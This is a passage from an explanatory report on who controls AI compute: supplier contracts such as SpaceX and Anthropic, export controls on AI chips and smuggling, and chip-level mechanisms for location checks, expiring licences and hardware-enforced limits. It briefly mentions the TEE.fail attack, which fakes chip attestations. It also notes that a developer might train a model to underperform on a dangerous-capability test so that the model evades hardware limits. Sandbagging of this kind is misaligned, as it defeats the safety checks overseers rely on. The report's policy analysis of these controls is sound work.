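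SpaceX also runs the site, so it could have had its technicians cut the power and dealt with any claim for damages afterward. In either case, Claude would have kept running on other suppliers' chips.

### How much each side needs the other

SpaceX told the SEC that it did not depend on Anthropic. It said that if the agreements ended, it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was scarce, or it could use the chips for its own models. An owner whose tenant has few alternatives, like the owner of Hart and Moore's yacht, is in a strong position. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that even Google was renting from SpaceX, for $920 million a month from October 2026.

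By autumn, SpaceX's claim of independence looked weaker. A single customer supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the two companies together supplied more than half of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX could still cut off Anthropic, but it would have to replace or forgo $3.1 billion a month.

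The longer non-cancellable period probably suited both companies. Anthropic needed time to find other chips, and SpaceX had become a listed company whose investors expected the rent.

### What one withdrawal would remove

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October and amended in November, shows how its compute is divided among suppliers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and that some last until 2045. An earlier reported figure of $518 billion covered only a decade.

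Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the main contracts. It estimates that the five with the biggest stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average. The estimate takes SpaceX at its full monthly rate and spreads each of the others evenly over its term. The same method gives each supplier's share:

| Supplier | Stated amount | Average cost per year | Share of the five | When Anthropic may leave |
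| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | $37.2 billion | 36% | On 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | $32.2 billion | 31% | Only on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | $15.6 billion | 15% | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | $11.0 billion | 11% | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
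| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | $6.8 billion | 7% | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it fails to deliver |

If SpaceX withdrew, Anthropic would lose about 36% of this compute by cost, but probably a smaller share of the computing power, because SpaceX's compute may be more expensive than the rest. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and described it as much more expensive than compute under long contracts. SpaceX earned almost the same amount from its largest customer that quarter, so much of the short-term compute may have been SpaceX's.

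However, SpaceX's share could be well above 36% in spring 2027, because much of the Broadcom capacity arrives only from that year. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) warns that SpaceX could leave before the replacements are ready. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing or buildings, or came with a right to terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that spending was due by the end of September 2027.

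Even so, a withdrawal would probably not stop Claude. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers and at most about 7% on free access to Claude. At least 66% went on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic treats all its compute as a single pool, so if that split still held, it could lose 36% of its compute and keep serving every customer by cutting back on research. Demand has grown since then, so the margin may be smaller now.

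SpaceX's leverage is therefore mostly over Anthropic's next model. It would be of little help to an owner alarmed by the current model, but could matter a good deal to one who wanted to slow the developer down.

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so it can't easily punish one of them by leaving. Any right a supplier has to suspend a customer for misuse would be separate from this obligation.

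These suppliers can also influence Anthropic by deciding what to sell it next. Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud companies might favour their own competing models when they allocate compute, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. This may already be happening. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. In response, Anthropic was leasing data centres of its own. Refusing to sell more compute is probably the easiest way for an owner to hold a developer back, because it breaks no contract and needs no explanation.

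### Shares, licences and exclusivity

A compute supplier can negotiate for shares in an AI developer as well as payment, but those shares may not carry votes. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, own non-voting shares in the company, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi. Under the structure described in the prospectus, Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

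In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. It also obtained licences to OpenAI's technology. While the exclusivity lasted, OpenAI could not simply move its work to another cloud company if Microsoft refused to supply it.

OpenAI's need for compute outgrew this arrangement. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, so OpenAI could get it elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. In an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI and rights to its models and products until 2032.

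Being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute gave Microsoft a way to stop OpenAI, at least until OpenAI could get out of the contract. Microsoft lost most of that power once OpenAI had other suppliers. The licence lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models in its own business, whoever owns the chips that OpenAI rents, but it does not let Microsoft switch off the copies OpenAI runs on other suppliers' chips.

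The clearest test of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came in November 2023, when OpenAI still depended on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, could not prevent it. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The threat of losing staff, not chips, seems to have secured his return, although Microsoft's offer was more credible because it had both the chips and a licence to continue the work.

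### When a financing company is the owner

Epoch AI gives Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana as an example of joint ownership. Under the deal Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the company that holds the campus, and Meta owns 20%. Meta leases the facilities for an initial four years, with options to extend, and manages construction and the property. Meta therefore makes most of the decisions that affect AI systems there, despite being the minority owner.

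The joint company pays for the buildings, power, cooling and network connections, so its lenders' security is the buildings and the rent from them. If the company defaulted, secured lenders could normally collect the rent, take over the property or sell it, depending on the loan terms, but none of these remedies would give them Meta's models.

Other financing companies own the chips themselves. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, relaying a Fortune report, describes a $63 billion deal from October 2026. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom has agreed to cover the difference.

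Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding, and the equipment sold for $15 billion. The guaranteed level would be $29 billion, so Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The guarantee would therefore give Broadcom a strong interest in keeping Anthropic in business.

The lenders might prefer to renegotiate and leave the chips where they are rather than repossess them. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer developers use them.

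Anthropic can also put off a default by issuing up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom to cover some lease payments. The notes pay 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at a discount. A shortage of cash could therefore make Broadcom, the chip supplier, a large creditor and then a shareholder before anyone removed any chips.

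### What an owner can see

An owner of compute can act on a model's behaviour only if it knows about that behaviour. Heim and colleagues explained that a cloud company can see a customer's billing records and network traffic but promises not to read the customer's data. This promise matters more when the owner is SpaceX, which trains competing models, than when it is an investment fund.

Confidential computing replaces part of that promise with a technical barrier. A processor that supports it prevents the operator's administrators from accessing a program's memory, usually by encrypting the memory with keys that stay inside the hardware. The H100 was the first Nvidia AI chip with this feature.

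The developer sends its software to the rented machine but keeps the weights encrypted. The machine produces an "attestation", a signed record that identifies its chip and the software it has loaded. The developer checks the signature and compares the record with what it expected. It releases the key that unlocks the weights inside the machine's protected area only if both checks pass.

The operator can still measure how much electricity the chips use and when and how much data enters and leaves, and it can switch the chips off. Confidential computing therefore takes away much of an owner's power to observe or copy a model, but not the power to stop it.

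The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors and showed that an attacker could use such keys to fake the attestations that tenants rely on, including those for Nvidia's AI chips. A data-centre operator has the necessary access every day, although it would lose customers if it were caught carrying out such an attack.

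Relying on compute owners to police AI developers is difficult when the owner is also a competitor. The developer then has good reasons to hide its weights from the owner, but hiding them well also makes it harder for the owner to notice when a model starts to misbehave.

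## Export licences and what happens to chips after sale

A company that sells a chip outright normally loses control over how the buyer uses it. The United States tries to keep some control through export rules that continue to apply to its most advanced AI chips after they go abroad. People disagree about how effective those rules are once someone else holds the chips in another country.

### What a licence covers

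The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, grants the licences. Its rules cover all goods of American origin and anything that is shipped from the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. They also cover foreign goods with enough American content, normally at least 25%, and some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. An AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence to go to Thailand, even if it never enters the United States.

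The company that first exports a chip may need a licence. So may a later owner who sends it to another country (a "reexport") or passes it to someone else in the same country (a "transfer (in-country)"). Many of the rules apply only to people with "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the user or use is forbidden, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

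A licence can also carry conditions. In January 2026, BIS published its terms for considering sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 (Federal Register, 2026). A seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American users, so a company that ships 100,000 H200s to American users can send at most 50,000 to China and Macau. Exports may not delay American orders. The buyer must screen its customers to keep prohibited companies from using the chips remotely, and every shipment must pass checks before it leaves the United States.

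Most of these conditions must be met before export, when the government can still stop the shipment. The duty to screen customers continues after export, but the buyer does the screening.

### Four years of changing rules

BIS announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and their stated aims included limiting China's ability to build advanced weapons, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated them and also covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Both sets of controls have been amended many times and remain the basis of the present system.

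In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that would have been exempt. Countries under an American arms embargo would have received no advanced chips. The remaining countries would have had national caps, which Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to Allied rationing in the First World War. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

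BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on China. Officials stopped presuming that they would refuse sales of H200-class chips and began to judge each application on its merits. The policy still allows these sales, but Nvidia says it has stopped making them, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg in December 2026.

Trade negotiations have also affected the controls. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes a rule that would automatically have restricted any company at least half owned by companies on an American blacklist. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Buyers who expect the next negotiation to weaken a rule have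 less reason to reorganise their businesses around it.

### Smuggling

A smuggler can have an apparently legitimate company in a third country buy the chips and then send them on to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors brought an indictment over $2.5 billion of servers. An indictment is only an accusation, and the sum doesn't show how many of the servers reached China.

$2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used in their draft treaty. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. If all the servers in the case had gone to China, they would have added roughly 8% to that total.

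In another case, Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

American law still applies to a smuggled chip, but BIS cannot get the chip back from a building in China or find out what it is computing. BIS can punish only people and companies within its reach, such as an American employee, a supplier with American customers or a reseller that wants more chips.

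### Renting the same chips abroad

Renting attracted less suspicion because it appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of advanced American chips as the controls on China tightened. Chinese companies could not buy the chips but could apparently rent time on them in these countries.

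BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this reading, the service was not an export because the customer received no chip, software or technology.

The best-known result is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that Moonshot trained it on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, and that the White House had said so in autumn 2026. The GB300 is from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and is more advanced than the H200, so a Chinese developer could rent better chips in Thailand than any American company could lawfully sell it.

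Fedasiuk also points out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. This suggests a large business serving foreign customers. It is weak evidence about China, however, because a company can buy chips through Singapore and install them anywhere.

For the United States, renting causes a less permanent loss of control over chips than smuggling. The Thai company still has the servers after the Chinese customer has used them, and it may want to buy newer ones. It therefore has something to lose if it ignores the United States, unlike the operator of a data centre in China stocked with smuggled chips.

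### The rule of November 2026

BIS tried to use this leverage with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it released for public inspection on 16 November. The rule took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Under the rule, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule still applies if the chips are sold through a middleman. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it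 also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company.

BIS sets the threshold in "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is how many trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million for all the chips that restricted companies can access, at one site or several linked ones. It would be exceeded by 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300s, according to the National Law Review article's figures.

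A limit of 758 H100s is low for training a frontier model. Running at 34% of their maximum speed, as Heim and colleagues assumed, that many chips would need about six months to match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, and more than 12 years to reach 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer could rent slightly fewer chips than the threshold from each of several data centres, but the rule would count the chips together if the developer linked them to work on one model.

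The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The company would still own the chips and wouldn't move them, but it would need a US licence first because 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. A supplier that sells chips without needing a licence must now warn the buyer about this requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

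Data centres that already provided this much compute to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS says they will otherwise "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban this business outright.

"Commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products, are also exempt, but only if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else. This could be hard to check, because the same chips could train a language model without the operator knowing.

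The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if their supplier reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence.

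BIS can't easily inspect thousands of foreign data centres, so it makes chip sellers gather information for it. A seller has to ask a data centre about its customers and their owners. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres' existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. Some will have to ask customers for details they have no duty to provide.

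BIS says it may also penalise governments that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from their countries, requiring more licences or lowering their status in the export system. These penalties could hurt a country such as Thailand much more than losing one data centre's Chinese customers would.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive the chips. But the rule's legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items, and a Chinese company that logs in to a server in Thailand does not receive an item in the ordinary sense.

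The rule gets around this by treating a new use of the chips as a transfer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre changes from a permitted use to a prohibited one, BIS counts this as a "transfer (in-country)" even if the data centre keeps the machines. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether the law allows every part of the rule. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department's lawyers considered the same question in the mid-2000s and concluded that the department lacked this authority.

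A court might accept BIS's definition for a data centre that bought its chips after the rule appeared, since the buyer knew the terms. The argument looks weaker for chips already abroad, whose owners bought them when BIS's published advice suggested they could rent out the computing power.

BIS also says that some earlier arrangements were already illegal. It now reads "for an entity" in the 2023 rule to include chips exported to a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It invites companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about earlier arrangements "contestable".

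The government was also divided about the new rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never left the country. It therefore does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The US government could use other laws against such a company, and US police and courts could enforce them there.

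### What Congress may add

An administration can undo export rules written by its predecessor, or reverse its own after successful talks in Beijing. Members of Congress want to put some of the restrictions into law and have attached three bills to the annual defence bill.

Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as advanced as the Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. H200 sales could apparently continue. The bill also contains measures against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Depending on their wording, these measures might give BIS authority it may now lack.

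The Match Act deals with the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies whose companies, such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, sell these machines. The United States would then impose its own controls on those companies' sales to China. An earlier version of the act would have banned the companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current version would require American permission. Supporters believe the act would make it harder for China to build rivals to Nvidia's chips, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen of Reuters.

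Control over servicing gives a state power over goods after their sale. Chipmaking machines need maintenance from their manufacturers, so denying service could reduce the output of a factory in China. It would do little to a data centre there, because an AI chip can run for years without help from Nvidia. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a tracking mechanism.

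By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Support for tighter controls grew in November after a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.

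According to Eastland's unnamed sources, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last congressional leader to approve including the three bills in the final defence package on 3 December. Negotiators expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In 2025, however, Nvidia and the White House got the similar Gain AI Act removed before the vote.

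### Whether licensing has reduced Chinese developers' compute

The best evidence that export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips is how few of them Chinese companies own. Epoch AI estimates that these companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the share located in China at 14%. Both figures are low for the world's second-largest economy. Nvidia has also told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

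Fedasiuk cites research by a former OpenAI researcher who found that nearly every frontier Chinese model, including Kimi K3, had been trained on frontier compute. If the finding is right, export controls have not achieved one of their aims, which was to stop Chinese developers from getting the best chips.

Both findings can be true, because the first concerns the quantity of compute and the second its quality. A developer needs only one large cluster for a few months to train a strong model, and could rent one even if Chinese companies as a whole had few chips. The developer would still have less compute for experiments, later models and serving customers.

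Smuggling and renting would have to take place on a very large scale to remove the shortage. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents. To raise the Chinese share from 5% to 15%, smuggling and renting together would have to supply about 2 million, or about 25 times the number that $2.5 billion would buy. Fedasiuk concedes that it is hard to assess how much compute Chinese developers rent in Southeast Asia, and nobody can observe how much those developers would have bought without the controls.

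Licensing has therefore probably reduced Chinese developers' total compute considerably, and pushed some of the rest into countries where the United States has more influence. It has clearly not stopped them from training competitive models. If data centres obey the November rule, its effect should be clearest in the next generation of Chinese models, since it cannot affect models that are already finished.

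### Which powers a licence gives the state

An export licence gives a state more power over a chip before it leaves the country than once it is abroad. How much power remains after export depends mainly on who has the chip and whether they need anything more from the United States.

| Power | Before export | Chips under licence in China | Chips that a foreign data centre rents out | Smuggled chips in China |
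| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the system | Can refuse the chips | Can refuse more chips | Can press the data centre to drop the customer | None |
| Observe it | Can ask who the buyer is and what the chips are for | Depends on the buyer's reports | Can get customers' names through chip sellers | None |
| Direct its use | Can set conditions | Can set conditions but seldom check them | Can exclude some customers and uses | None |
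| Alter it | None | None | None | None |
| Keep copies from spreading | None | None | None | None |

The power to stop is the strongest of these, but BIS relies on others to enforce it. If the Malaysian company in the example kept serving its Chinese customer without a licence, BIS could not switch off the chips. It could ban sales to the company, which would matter a great deal if the company planned to install Nvidia's next generation of chips. But if the company meant to run its current chips until they wore out, it could ignore the ban for years unless the Malaysian government intervened.

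The customer could also move its work to another country. Losing 1,000 chips in Malaysia would interrupt its training run, but it might continue the run in China on whatever chips it had there.

The AI Diffusion Rule's control on exports of weights would have changed the last row of the table. It would not have restricted Kimi K3, however, because Moonshot published the weights.

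## Building legal limits into the chips

The Malaysian data centre could defy BIS because its chips would run just as well without an American licence. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed chips that could prove their location, stop working when a permission expires, or record and limit what they compute. The dispute is over whether any of these features can enforce a legal right against someone who has the chip in their own building.

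### Locating a chip by timing its replies

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that timed signals would locate a chip less precisely than GPS but are harder to fake. In the proposed method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with the secret key that advanced AI chips already carry to prove their identity, then sends it back. The server checks the signature and how long the reply took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

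A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the question, the signal spent about 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and the equipment along the route adds delay. Holding the reply back for another 10 milliseconds would raise that limit to 2,000 km, but no delay can make the chip seem closer than it is.

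Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could also use fast links to shorten the measured time. If the server estimates distance from typical internet delays, this could make the chip seem closer than it is. It would be more cautious to calculate the distance using the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, which no link can exceed. A 10-millisecond round trip would then put the chip within 1,500 km of the server.

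Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark server is about 300 km away in Singapore. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there, even on the cautious assumption. A 30-millisecond reply could come from either Kuala Lumpur or southern China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China.

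Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a way of combining their measurements that still works if an adversary controls some of the servers.

A fast reply proves that the chip's key was within range at that moment. The chip was too, unless someone had extracted the key. The reply does not show who owns the chip, who is using it or what it is computing. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand, and a location check would have confirmed that the servers were there without revealing who was using them.

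A slow or missing reply proves even less, because the chip could be in China, under repair or on a congested network. The method also works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it cannot track a shipment. American authorities have secretly put physical trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

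### Licences that expire

A location check gives a regulator information but leaves the chip running, whereas an expiring licence could stop it. The issuer would sign a digital licence that identifies the chip and gives an end date. The chip would check the signature and date before it started work. The data centre would have to request a new licence before the old one expired, and the chip would stop if none arrived. The issuer could therefore stop the chip by not renewing its licence, without having to find the chip or send it a command.

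The length of the licence determines how long seized chips keep working. In the earlier example of the pooled chips, country A seized 40,000 of them and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If A had renewed 90-day licences just before the seizure, it would finish the run about two months before the chips stopped. Weekly licences would stop the chips within a week. But with weekly licences, a week-long failure of the issuer's systems would also stop every other chip that relied on them, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong.

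The chip would also need a clock that its holder couldn't turn back, and protection against reinstalling old firmware, the built-in software that would check the licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that H100s appear to have this firmware protection. That protection is probably not secure enough, so this kind of control may need new chips.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He has wanted such licences since at least 2025, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* noted that preventing an unlicensed chip from starting would be much harder than locating it.

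### Limits and records on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which each AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count, encrypt and sign it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.

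Such a device could provide trustworthy records. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 H100s under the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. After about 19 days at half its maximum speed, each chip has performed 8 × 10^20 operations. The guarantee processors add up their counts, get 8 × 10^23, and issue a signed statement that the training used fewer than 10^24 operations. An inspector learns that the developer obeyed the limit, but not the exact total or how the model works.

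The processors could also enforce the limit by halting the training about five days later, when the total reached 10^24. This would largely answer the 1946 consultants' objection that inspectors could not tell permitted work from forbidden work.

A guarantee processor could also encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. A foreign data centre could then run the model without being able to copy it. Location checks and expiring licences would not stop copies from spreading.

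Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. They also concede that some rules would be hard to write. For example, a device could refuse to continue training a model that scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer might train the model to do badly on the test.

The three mechanisms are at different stages of development, and they respond differently to a possessor who won't cooperate.

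| Mechanism | Stage in late 2026 | If the possessor refuses to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timed location checks | Prototype for the H100, followed by Nvidia's own location software, now in use | The chip keeps running, and the regulator has a reason to investigate |
| Expiring licences | Design | The chip stops on the end date |
| Guarantee processors | Design, building on confidential computing, which is in use | The device can block forbidden work, and can erase its keys or disable the chip if someone opens it |

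All three depend on secrets inside the chip, and anyone who has the chip can attack those secrets in private for as long as they like. The TEE.fail attack showed that such protection can fail. Breaking into each chip separately would be expensive for a smuggler with 50,000 chips, but a single software flaw could unlock all of them at once.

An imperfect location check can still be useful because it makes smuggling more expensive. An expiring licence has to be more reliable, because a chip whose licence check no longer works would keep running until its hardware failed.

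### What tracking would cost and achieve

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of locating chips. It judged each method by its accuracy, its security, whether its results could be verified, and how easily a regulator could repeat it. CSET preferred a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It judged timed signals more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail in their chips.

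CSET expects the system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Timed signals would be more cost-effective than inspections and easier to extend as the number of chips grew. The system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET believes the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. For a million exported chips, the higher server estimate comes to $12.50 per chip a year, while an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. But these estimates cover only the technology, and someone would still have to investigate the chips that failed to reply. BIS is already short of money, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would be enough.

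Another proposed test doesn't depend on the chip's own security. BIS would pick chips at random from a register and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If an owner had diverted 10% of a large order, a request for 20 chips from that order would have about an 88% chance of including at least one diverted chip. The staff would have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

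CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run any tracking system, to avoid conflicts of interest. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* says Nvidia's system relies on servers that Nvidia runs. The company would have to report its own paying customers. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia understated its sales to Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips in its account to the government, which makes CSET's advice look sensible.

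### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, deals with tracking but not licences to operate. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether anyone had illegally diverted the chips.

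Under the Act, both timed signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as mechanisms, and the department would decide which to require. In December 2026, Eastland still described the choice as one between location tracking and inventory monitoring. The Act might therefore put nothing new inside the chips.

The department would also have a year to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. This would make a missing reply important even though it proves little by itself.

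Stronger mechanisms would come later, if at all. The department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, the mechanisms might not be required until December 2030, when a chip exported today would be four years old.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says the text forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or "geofencing", which would stop a chip outside a permitted area. The government could not use this Act to demand a kill switch, but the clause would not prevent a manufacturer from building one or a later law from requiring one.

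### Whether the industry can do it

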